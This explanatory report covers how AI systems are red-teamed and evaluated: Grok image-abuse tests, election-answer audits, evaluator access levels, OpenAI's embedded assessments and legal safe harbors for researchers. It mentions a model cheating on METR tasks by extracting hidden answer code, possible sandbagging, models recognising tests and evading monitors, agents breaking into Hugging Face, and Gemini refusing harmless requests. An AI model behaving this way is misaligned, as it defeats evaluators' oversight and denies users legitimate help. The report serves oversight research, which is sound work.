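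A fixed list lets testers repeat the test after an update and try the same prompts on a competitor's product, as the Reuters reporters did. It also makes them test for dull or unpleasant harms they would otherwise skip. But it leaves out any harm its writers didn't think of. X's January announcement mentioned "revealing clothing such as bikinis". Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. A tester whose list included only bikinis would have reported that the fix worked.

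Fontana and colleagues drew their categories from the conversations. They had an AI model summarise each abusive exchange and group similar requests, then checked the groups. This produced eleven overlapping kinds of request. About 60% of the exchanges involved making clothes more revealing, 20% changed the person's pose or the camera angle, and 15% changed the material, for example by making a dress transparent. Only 5% involved swimwear. The researchers counted only requests that Grok fulfilled, so that figure is probably low partly because X was blocking bikinis. Still, a filter or test built around nudity and sexual keywords would miss much of what people were doing.

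Open-ended searches can find harms that were not on anyone's list. Bouchaud collected Grok's images without filtering for any subject and found Nazi and Islamic State propaganda among the bikini images. But the results depend heavily on who is searching. Feffer and colleagues found that testers short of time repeat the easiest attack. And if testers' notes don't mention a particular harm, a reader can't tell whether they looked for it.

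Most good exercises will need both. Indicator's guide, written by someone who set up a red team for harmful content at Google, starts with defining the harms and inventing personas (imagined users with particular aims). The tester then writes a library of prompts, explores, and sorts the successful attacks by type of failure, and only then builds a more efficient attack. Recording the time spent on each affected group would help readers tell whether an empty row in the results means that testers found no harm or that they barely looked.

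### Why ordinary use is harder to test than attack

A tester who plays an attacker knows what the attacker wants, so they can tell when the attack has worked. If the aim is to get bomb-making instructions, the tester can check whether the reply contains them. Someone testing ordinary use has no such target. People might type an enormous range of reasonable things, most of the replies are fine, and the bad ones may not look bad to the person reading them.

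In 2023, Adversarial Nibbler searched for harmless-looking prompts that produce unsafe pictures. A prompt about the beach can produce nudity because the model fills in whatever the user leaves out, using patterns in its training pictures. A filter that checks only the words will miss this. Checking the pictures automatically helps, but the organisers reported that automated checks had labelled as safe 14% of the images that people considered harmful.

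The challenge still relied on people who were looking for failures, so it could show that innocent wording sometimes produces harmful pictures, but not how often this happens to people who aren't trying to cause it. Suppose one ordinary request in a thousand produces a harmful picture. A tester who tries a hundred such requests has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures, and would need to try roughly 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At the same rate, the pictures Grok produced in those nine days would include about 4,400 harmful ones.

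The Grok requests don't fit neatly under either attack or ordinary use. X and xAI told the Canadian regulator that "adversarial users" had got round the safeguards with innocent-looking words such as "paint" and "floss". Some users did this, but many simply asked for a bikini, using the feature much as its design encouraged. Unlike the typical beach prompt, these requests usually came from people who knew what they were doing to the person in the picture.

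The same instruction can be harmless, as when a clothes shop wants to swap the outfit on a model who has agreed to it. Whether a request is abusive depends on who is in the photograph and whether that person consented, and neither fact appears in the prompt. Fontana and colleagues conclude that safeguards have to assess the whole conversation, including the original picture, any reference image and the combined effect of several edits. Testers should record a situation with each prompt. They can try the same edit on a tester's own photo and on a synthetic stranger, with and without a stated refusal of consent, and compare the results.

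### Election questions and expert judges

Ordinary use is easier to test when somebody knows the right answers. The AI Democracy Projects had this advantage in January 2024, when election officials and other specialists rated answers from GPT-4, Claude, Gemini, Llama 2 and Mixtral. They judged about half the answers inaccurate and about 40% harmful. When asked where to vote in postal code 19121, a largely Black area of Philadelphia, Gemini replied that no such voting precinct existed.

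No attacker was involved, and customer complaints might never have revealed the problem, because a voter who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain. A general test of factual knowledge could have missed it too. It took people who deal with voters to recognize that a small error about a deadline or a polling place can keep someone from voting.

The organisers had tested the models through the interfaces that software developers use, and some companies objected that the public chatbots might answer differently. The objection is fair if the percentages are taken as a guide to what voters saw, though other businesses build products on the same interfaces. All five models are long out of date, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

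The same project used the method again later in 2024 to compare election answers in English and Spanish, and found errors in 52% of the Spanish answers and 43% of the English ones. Testing only in English would have left out the voters whom the models served worse. The choice of raters also affects which harms a test finds. Officials are good judges of whether an answer is legally correct, but they may not know which answers would discourage a nervous first-time voter from voting.

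### When one group's fix is another group's complaint

Election officials can settle many of their disagreements by looking up the law, but Google had no comparable rules to consult when it changed how Gemini pictured chief executives. The complaint behind the change was reasonable, since a tool that always draws the boss as white and male repeats a stereotype to millions of people. After the same change produced the racially diverse Nazi-era soldiers, Google paused Gemini's pictures of people. It said it had failed to allow for prompts where showing a range of people was clearly wrong, and that the model had become too cautious and was refusing harmless requests.

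Part of the dispute over Google's image tool came from an ordinary engineering mistake. "A chief executive" leaves the person's race open, while "a German soldier in 1943" largely settles it, and a tool can treat the two prompts differently. Testers who had kept both kinds of prompt in the same set would have seen results for the second get worse as results for the first improved. Even a perfect fix would have left a disagreement that more testing can't resolve. Some people want pictures of executives to match the present workforce, others want them to show a wider range of people, and others object to the company adjusting the pictures at all.

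Testers can keep disagreement between groups visible. Suppose ten people from each of two groups judge a picture, and nine in the first group call it harmful but only two in the second do. When the judgments are pooled, eleven of the twenty people object, so a majority rule records a flaw. If one fewer person in each group had objected, the same rule would record no flaw, although the groups would be just as far apart.

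A better record would include every rating, the rater's reason, any connection the rater has to the harm, and what each group wanted to see instead. If somebody has to make a single decision, the record should also name that person and the rule they used. After a fix, testers should rerun the prompts behind both groups' complaints to see who gained and who lost.

Fontana and colleagues did some of this. Three of them separately labelled the same 200 conversations, and their agreement on each of two questions was about 0.73, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They used a majority vote to check their AI model, but they also published the reasons they had disagreed. Sometimes they couldn't tell whether a picture showed a real person, and sometimes they differed over whether it was intimate. A single researcher then reviewed the 2,643 conversations the model had flagged,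 to spare the others from seeing them. That was humane, but the researchers acknowledge that it made the final count depend on one person's sense of what is intimate.

Testers should record both sides of a disagreement about harm, but they don't have to compromise between them. A man who asks Grok for a picture of a woman may consider it a harmless joke, and she may completely disagree. Because the picture shows her body, his enjoyment of it doesn't replace her consent.

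## Getting access and staying independent

The Reuters reporters who tested Grok had the same access as any other user. They could show what Grok did with a photograph of a clothed person, but not how many people had made the same request, which filters xAI had switched on, or whether its staff had expected the abuse. Canada's privacy regulator later got some of those answers through a formal investigation. Evaluators without legal powers have to ask the developer for this information, and the developer sets the conditions for access.

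### What each level of access can reveal

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give evaluators "appropriate" access. To clarify what that might mean, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort evaluators' access into three levels in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. The table lists the public product first, then their three levels.

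| Access | What evaluators can do | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | Use the system as any customer does | Harm that users and the people around them face now | Dangers before release, and abilities hidden behind filters |
| Level 1 (black-box) | Question the model before release, with and without filters, and read summaries of its training and safeguards | Obvious flaws, and how much work the filters are doing | Rare behaviour and hidden triggers |
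| Level 2 (grey-box) | Also retrain the model on their own examples, see the probability of each word, and read how the developer ran its tests | Abilities that ordinary questions don't bring out, and small differences in treatment | Problems detectable only in the model's inner workings |
| Level 3 (white-box) | Also inspect and change the model's inner calculations, and read full internal test reports | Concealed abilities, and whether the developer's claims match its evidence | What happens to people once the product is in use |

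Although Level 1 is called "black-box" access, it lets evaluators question a version of the model that its developer never trained to refuse, and read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. When an ordinary model refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, testers can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has been trained not to share it. Testing the version without refusal training helps them find out. But nobody can try every prompt, and a model that misbehaves only after a particular trigger phrase could pass thousands of tests.

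At level 2, evaluators can retrain the model on examples of their own, which sometimes brings out abilities that safety training had covered up. They can also see how likely the model was to give each possible answer. Charnock and colleagues value this because it makes capability tests more precise, but it would help with discrimination too. Suppose a hiring model must answer A or B to choose between two applicants, and picks A 60% of the time. An evaluator who can only collect answers would have to ask about 100 times to get within ten percentage points of that figure. To find out whether a woman's name in place of a man's shifts it by three points would take thousands of tries. With the probabilities in view, one query for each version may be enough. (This works less well if the model reasons at length first, because the reasoning varies from one run to the next.)

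Level 3 lets evaluators work on the model's internal calculations. On models whose weights anyone can download, such methods have revealed harmful behaviour that questioning alone missed, and possible cases of a model deliberately doing badly on a test. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried these methods on a closed commercial model as of January 2026.

Evaluators need documents and time as much as they need access to the model. At the low end, a developer may only answer yes or no to their questions. OpenAI once confirmed to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict its own, and readers had to take OpenAI's word for that. At the high end, evaluators read full transcripts of the developer's tests and can spot a bad method or a selective summary, but this takes weeks. The researchers call level 1 current "best practice"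 and include at least 20 working days in it, yet Britain's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Charnock and colleagues wrote only about dangerous capabilities, and their list of useful information reflects this. It runs from the make-up of the training data to the settings of safety filters. Someone testing for harm to people in photographs would want complaints, removal requests and a sample of what users ask for, but the closest item on the list is the types of incident a company tracks.

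### Why early access matters

Even a skilled evaluator can end up relying on the developer's numbers. In June 2026 METR reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had tested with close to level 1 access, including a version without the usual safeguards. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

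The estimate was 11.3 hours if the cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours (with a range from 13 to 11,400) if those attempts were left out. METR trusted none of these figures. It based its judgment that the model was not far ahead of others partly on the general trend in AI and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

METR found it reassuring that the model's misbehaviour was so easy to see, because it suggested OpenAI would also notice something worse. But a later model might seem to behave well only because training had taught it to escape detection. METR wrote that a test just before release can't rule this out, because doing so would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

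Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) takes the argument further. Some dangers arise long before release, while a company is developing a model and its own staff are using it. Others depend on procedures, such as whether monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the behaviour behind the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo wanted to be an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the point about timing holds regardless of who does the testing.

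### Five tests of independence

Access alone doesn't make anyone independent. A developer's own employees have more of it than any outsider will get. To judge how far an evaluator controls the work, a reader can put five questions to the agreement:

1. Who pays? Free computing time counts, and so does the hope of a contract or a job later.
2. Who chooses the question? Complete freedom inside a narrow assignment may still leave the main problem outside it.
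3. Whom may the evaluators talk to, and does a manager have to approve the conversation?
4. Who approves publication? Cutting a trade secret is different from cutting a conclusion.
5. Who can end the access, and can they do it because of what the evaluators found?

These questions are about what a developer has the power to do rather than what it does. An evaluator who knows that the developer holds a veto may write more cautiously, even if the developer goes years without using it.

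METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol is unusually frank about the limits on what METR could publish. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. The two sides informally agreed that OpenAI would review the text for secrets, not for its conclusions about safety. METR says it changed no conclusions and softened no wording because of the review. But OpenAI could legally block conclusions that rested on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the work as "robust formal oversight". METR's earlier review of gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI published, records that one passage was removed and no conclusions changed.

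That is reasonably good evidence of how OpenAI behaved, but much weaker evidence of what would happen if METR found something that could delay a launch. The understanding was informal, and neither report contained such a finding.

METR used a different arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, along with information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote each developer a private report and then a public version, but the developers first decided which non-public facts it could disclose. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not anyone is releasing a model. This has an advantage over testing before a launch, because the evaluators don't face a release deadline.

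### OpenAI's promise

In September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face break-in alarmed people across the field, Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators at OpenAI "employee-like access" too. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed these commitments but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on companies' decisions.

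OpenAI soon published its own expectations. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company named four areas for outside assessors to work on and seven principles for them to follow, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before publication. Published priorities help evaluators prepare and make it easier to notice what a company has left out. They also let OpenAI be the first to say what outsiders should examine.

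### Three dismissals

On October 1 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

OpenAI has said little about why. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company announced that an inquiry had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company spoke of a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics, and did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging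 Face incident.

Korbak says OpenAI told him, aloud but not in writing, that it was firing him over the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her because she had opened an executive's email. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. Only Korbak says OpenAI cited communication with METR, so it would be wrong to say that all three were dismissed for sharing information with it.

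Their joint letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies answers the accusations in more detail. Korbak, Wang and Balesni say in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the company was still developing its policy on the Hugging Face investigation during the work, and that Korbak tried to follow the policy as it stood at the time. Balesni was working with people at other companies to preserve developers' ability to monitor their models. He says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang had been given access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access, but it failed to do so. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she says, she told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking information about a new OpenAI model to the press.

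Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI may be unable to give its evidence without exposing the information it wants to protect, and the three former employees are defending their reputations. Some of the damage to outside evaluation occurs whoever is right, because an OpenAI employee who has read both accounts still doesn't know what she may tell an evaluator and is safest saying nothing.

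The former employees feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to stop working with METR or to give evaluators much narrower access. But OpenAI signed another agreement with METR the following month. The former employees had also asked OpenAI to write down how its staff may work with outside organisations. It did, though the rules were probably stricter than they had in mind.

### The November terms

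OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four organisations whose staff would work inside the company. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the announcement at length and considers the four organisations credible choices.

| Assessor | Assignment | An important condition |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it formally or Apollo can establish it independently |
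| Goodfire | Analysing models' inner workings to monitor and debug training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | Sets its own priorities, but within that run and the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation | Cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

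METR can examine versions of the model from different points in its reinforcement learning, the training in which a model makes many attempts at a task and receives rewards for the good ones. It can also examine records of what the model did and what OpenAI's monitors flagged. The two organisations have also agreed in outline on a second assessment, this one of the monitors.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in enough detail to apply all five tests. The nonprofit takes no money from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve the individual Transluce staff members and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company could in principle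 use this power to turn away a critic, even though the screening sounds reasonable.

Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI may ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions affected its conclusions, and will list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body outside management will see the evidence.

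The restriction on internal models is harder to defend. The pilot covers at least one of them, and Apollo argues that some of the worst risks first appear in such models. Removing technical details would protect OpenAI's secrets, but a ban on publishing any result about an internal model also keeps the public from learning that a problem exists.

The pilot was due to begin in early December and last six weeks. The two sides planned to follow it with a broader assessment in early 2027 but had not settled the details. Transluce may therefore be writing its first report while negotiating for the access it needs for the second, which could influence what it writes even if nobody makes a threat.

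Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Apollo strongly values its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work in public. OpenAI can ask Apollo to cut confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but can't ask for cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal.

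### "Imagine being an 'employee'"

Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, Apollo has to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the four groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. "Imagine being an 'employee'" under such rules, Von Arx said.

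Her point about conversations is practical, because evaluators can look up answers to their existing questions in documents, but a colleague at lunch may mention a question nobody had thought to ask. An employee with a worry is also unlikely to raise it through a channel that requires notifying the company first.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to start it, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling an agreement with the White House and didn't mention the September pledge.

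OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. This is a fair defence of starting small, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised employee-like access when the company wasn't ready to provide it.

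By early December, Apollo and OpenAI also disagreed about the scope of the assignment. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating it as "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Researchers at Nightingale thought this could leave Apollo unable to reach a definite result. OpenAI called the complaint a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026).

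The November announcement partly supports Apollo's complaint. It listed four claims for Apollo to assess, covering training, safety tests, internal use and whether monitors could detect the relevant reasoning, and it mentioned "models" in the plural. But it divided the work into two stages and promised only "selected" models for the first, so OpenAI can read it narrowly. Both partners were willing, yet within three weeks they read the agreement very differently, so it needed either more precise wording or somebody else to interpret it. Under Transluce's agreement, disputes go to a contact at OpenAI, then to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also go to the committee directly, but nobody outside OpenAI and its foundation has the final say.

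### Anthropic and the evidence readers can't see

Anthropic made its pledge before OpenAI did. Two METR reviews from the autumn of 2026 give a good idea of what Anthropic has shown outsiders and what it has kept from readers. In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers didn't intend). METR's best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, but it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

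In November METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period ending in October 2025. It thought AI's help with the research probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

That reason deserves some weight, because publishing a method for faster progress could make everyone less safe. Readers still can't check the estimate. But at least in the October review, the evaluator was able to tell them which way the hidden evidence pointed, which they couldn't have learned from the company's own account.

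METR's willingness to criticise is also evidence of its independence. It said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, which you wouldn't expect from an evaluator worried mainly about being invited back. But readers see only the criticisms that evaluators publish, and can't tell how many others, if any, evaluators decided weren't worth the trouble.

### Who pays the evaluators

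Evaluators who refuse a developer's money can still depend on the developer for computing time. Tests of the largest models need a lot of it, and OpenAI is providing it for Transluce. Staff salaries have to come from elsewhere, and whoever pays them will have some influence over which harms the staff study.

Goodfire's position is the most ambiguous. Its researchers analyse the inside of the model, which outsiders had not done on a closed model as of January, but they do it mainly for OpenAI's benefit. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down because it thought it could be more useful on its own. That suggests Goodfire values its independence, although it is awkward to publish a critical report about a possible buyer. Goodfire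 may well make OpenAI's models safer, but its work is closer to specialist consulting than to independent scrutiny.

People also move between the two sides. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo before joining OpenAI, and Wang had led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute. The field is small and each side needs the other's expertise, so banning such moves would probably do more harm than good. The usual remedies are disclosing conflicts and cooling-off periods, and OpenAI's rules for embedded assessments include a section on both.

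### Secrets, security and time to fix

Developers have good reasons for some of their limits on access. Charnock and colleagues describe how evaluators with access to word probabilities could work out details of a model's size and design. An evaluator who learns how to get past a safety filter has information that criminals would want. Someone who works with several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Supervising outside evaluators also takes time from people who could be fixing flaws, and a month of testing can delay a launch.

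Most of these problems have ordinary solutions. Evaluators can run deep tests through an interface while the model stays on the developer's servers, or work on site with accounts that expire. Bank examiners and drug inspectors see sensitive material under similar precautions. The researchers argue that developers could already offer level 2 access without much added risk. This is a sensible judgement, based on public information about current practice and on safeguards in other industries, but nobody has yet properly tested the full package.

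A company can also reasonably ask for time to fix a flaw before the details are published, if publishing them would help people exploit it. The delay needs an end date, because otherwise the company could prevent publication indefinitely by not fixing the flaw. A delay makes little sense for a finding that can't be exploited, such as the discovery that a company never tested a feature before launch.

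These arguments all concern information, and none is a reason for the developer to choose the question, pick the evaluators or decide whether to have them back. A company could protect all its secrets and still agree in advance to a fixed period of access that it can't cut short because of what the evaluators find. It could also limit its review of the report to a written list of confidential subjects and let an outsider settle disputes.

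Companies don't usually offer such terms voluntarily, because they gain more by granting access as a favour. They get public credit for it and can narrow it later if it becomes uncomfortable. OpenAI could present its November announcement as a step forward even though it offered less than Altman had promised in September, because no contract or law bound the company to his promise. The EU's code of practice is a partial exception. Its signatories have accepted some duty to give evaluators access and time, at least for the largest risks, but the word "appropriate" leaves them a lot of discretion.

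An evaluator offered poor terms can refuse, which protects its reputation but may leave the public knowing nothing, or accept and lend its name to the company's programme. Apollo and Transluce accepted access and published their conditions, which seems the better choice as long as they are prepared to say when the access was too limited to support a conclusion.

### Whose harms the new access serves

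Almost all of this access is for research on catastrophic risk. The four assignments at OpenAI concern whether models deceive their developers or subvert or escape their control. None is about discrimination, image abuse or wrong advice. For its earlier GPT-5, OpenAI lists outside testing of long-running autonomous work, scheming, evading oversight, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. Transluce is a partial exception because its pilot covers manipulation, which can hurt ordinary users, and its other work includes child safety.

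Part of the imbalance makes sense. Nobody can learn from a public chat window whether a model's training rewarded it for deceiving its developers, whereas the Reuters reporters needed no special access to test Grok. A model that escaped control could also hurt huge numbers of people who had never used it.

Many everyday harms, such as bias in hiring software or abusive pictures made in private chats, are also invisible from outside. To study them, an evaluator would need the version of the product that employers use, a sample of real requests with names removed, records of complaints and the company's responses, and access to new features before launch. Two weeks of testing X's "Edit Image" button before December 23, together with xAI's risk assessment, would have been more useful to the women in the photographs than access to the model's weights.

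Hardly any of this would reveal how to build a competing model. The serious obstacle is users' privacy, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and removing their names doesn't always hide who they are. Having screened staff read a limited sample on the company's devices would reduce that risk. OpenAI has already arranged for Transluce to work similarly on transcripts from its training and tests, and it could offer the same arrangement to people who study hiring or image abuse.

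## Testing lawfully, with or without permission

The evaluators working inside OpenAI have signed agreements, but most people who might test an AI system for the public have only an ordinary account. They opened it by accepting terms of service, the contract between user and developer, which usually forbid the prompts needed for red teaming. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot will write abuse about a religious minority, and whether the same company's image tool will make fake nude pictures of strangers. The company may close her account or claim that she broke the contract. US laws on hacking and copyright might also apply, and some of the pictures could be illegal. Losing the account is the most likely of these outcomes, and a conviction over the pictures would be the most serious.

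### Accounts and contracts

Developers' terms usually include a usage policy that bans users from asking for certain things, including many that are legal. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of the leading systems ruled out research into most sensitive flaws. A tester could break these terms by trying to get hate speech, misinformation or abusive images out of a model. Developers often said they supported outside research, but didn't make clear which research they would allow.

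The developer enforces these rules itself and can close an account without giving a reason. The researchers examined seven companies and found an appeals process at only three.

The researchers knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, and that Midjourney had suspended the most. Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's 23 authors, had helped show that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". The company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or refund, which soon cost him hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to start again.

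OpenAI, by contrast, often enforced its policy loosely. The researchers withheld the details of most suspensions to protect the people involved. They also drew on informal conversations with colleagues who had started this kind of work, so their evidence leaves out anyone who was too worried to try.

Fear of a ban also affects what people test. Some researchers chose milder prompts, or tested text because images seemed more likely to get them banned. Many worked on Meta's Llama 2, whose weights they could download and run on their own machines without risking suspension. This is a sensible way to protect their careers, but it tells the public little about products available only through a company's website.

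Breaking the terms is also a breach of contract, and the company could sue. A court would normally award it whatever the breach had cost, which for a few hundred test prompts is close to nothing. The threats in the terms can still sound alarming. Midjourney warned in its terms that if users knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property and that cost the company money, "we're going to come find You". The licence for Llama 2 ended a user's access if they used its output in a lawsuit over intellectual property. Longpre and colleagues' examples from AI are suspensions and clauses like these, rather than judgments against testers. Contract law seems to work mainly as a deterrent, because a graduate student can't afford to defend a lawsuit, even one she might win.

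### Hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, forbids people to access a computer without authorisation or to go beyond the access they have. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and companies can sue.

The Supreme Court has made it harder to treat typing a forbidden question into a chat window as hacking. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), it held that people exceed their authorized access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they use permitted parts for a forbidden purpose. The Court left open whether a contract alone can put something off limits. The ruling is also less reassuring for someone who opens a new account after the company has closed their old one.

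In 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy that "good-faith security research should not be charged" under the act. Good-faith research is testing meant to find and report flaws, done with care to avoid causing harm. The policy covers only security flaws, and a chatbot insulting a religious minority may not count as one. The policy also doesn't prevent companies from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it. Ilona Cohen, the chief legal officer of HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting flaws, said the policy had helped security researchers but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (Johnson, 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). HackerOne had asked the department to clarify this and was still waiting for guidance in January 2026.

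Security researchers have faced legal action under the act, so the worry has some basis. In AI, the nearest example in Longpre and colleagues' paper comes from the *New York Times*' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. In asking the court to dismiss the case, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to get its evidence. OpenAI was defending itself, and both sides were large organisations with lawyers. A tester without a lawyer could still reasonably conclude that a company may call her methods hacking if her findings would cost it enough money.

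### Copyright law and the 2024 decision

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans getting round technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the copy protection on a film. Copyright owners and other injured companies can sue, and prosecutors can charge people who do it wilfully for profit. AI models run on copyrighted software, so researchers worried that a prompt designed to defeat a model's safeguards might violate the ban, and they asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption.

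In 2024 the Librarian of Congress, who oversees the Office, refused. The reason was better news than the refusal, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy explains, because the Office thought researchers using the common techniques didn't need an exemption. In its view, none of the following breaks Section 1201:

- using prompts that get round a model's safeguards
- opening a new account after a ban
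- getting past limits on how fast a user can send requests

A company that threatens to sue over any of these under Section 1201 now has a weak case. Testers who break encryption or other digital locks for purposes other than security still face that risk, and a court could disagree with the Office. The decision also covers only Section 1201. A researcher who opens a second account after a ban probably hasn't violated that statute, but she has probably broken her contract again, and a company might still invoke the anti-hacking law.

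The Center campaigns for legal protection, and allies of its cause took part in the case, so it has an interest in presenting the outcome as a partial victory. But its reading of the three techniques is specific enough for a lawyer to check against the Office's published recommendation. The Office reviews exemptions every three years, so researchers can expect to try again in 2027.

### When the output is itself a crime

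A company can waive its own terms and promise not to sue, but it can't permit anyone to commit a crime. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this limit on their proposal. In some countries, knowingly asking a model for certain pictures is an offence whatever the purpose, and police and prosecutors enforce that law.

Testers can often avoid the problem with pictures of adults by getting consent. The Reuters reporters who tested Grok used photographs of themselves and of colleagues who had agreed. Our researcher could do the same with her image tool, at least where the law depends on consent. Nobody can consent to a sexual image on a child's behalf, so child sexual abuse imagery needs its own legal solution.

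### A safe harbor in two halves

A safe harbor is a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from account bans, lawsuits or prosecution. In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to voluntarily offer two protections, one against lawsuits and one against account bans, because a researcher who has only the first can still lose her account.

Under the legal half, a company promises not to sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its published rules for reporting flaws. It agrees to treat the research as authorised under the anti-hacking law, to make no claim under Section 1201 and to waive the parts of its terms that would forbid the work. If someone else takes the researcher to court, the company says publicly that she acted in good faith.

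Under the technical half, the company makes all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. It can't limit research merely because the results might hurt its interests. If it suspends an account by mistake, it must offer a transparent appeal and restore access.

Both halves would cover any behaviour that the usage policy forbids. This was a large change, because companies' existing safe harbors mostly covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into someone else's account. Meta and Anthropic also kept the "sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. This left researchers with little protection, because the company could withdraw it after reading their findings. Longpre and colleagues thought that removing that discretion was the most important condition of the legal half.

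### Telling a researcher from a misuser

If 10,000 people ask an image tool for something abusive and 50 of them are testers, a rule that spared anyone who claimed to be a researcher would soon lead the rest to make the same claim. Under the proposal, being spared therefore depends on what people do, with little regard for who they say they are.

To qualify, a tester must test only the systems the company has opened to research, and must report any flaws promptly. She must keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for longer if publishing them would be illegal. She must not invade anyone's privacy or disrupt the service. If she comes across other people's data, she must stop, report it and delete her copies. A harasser who posts his results on a forum doesn't meet these conditions, even if he typed the same prompts.

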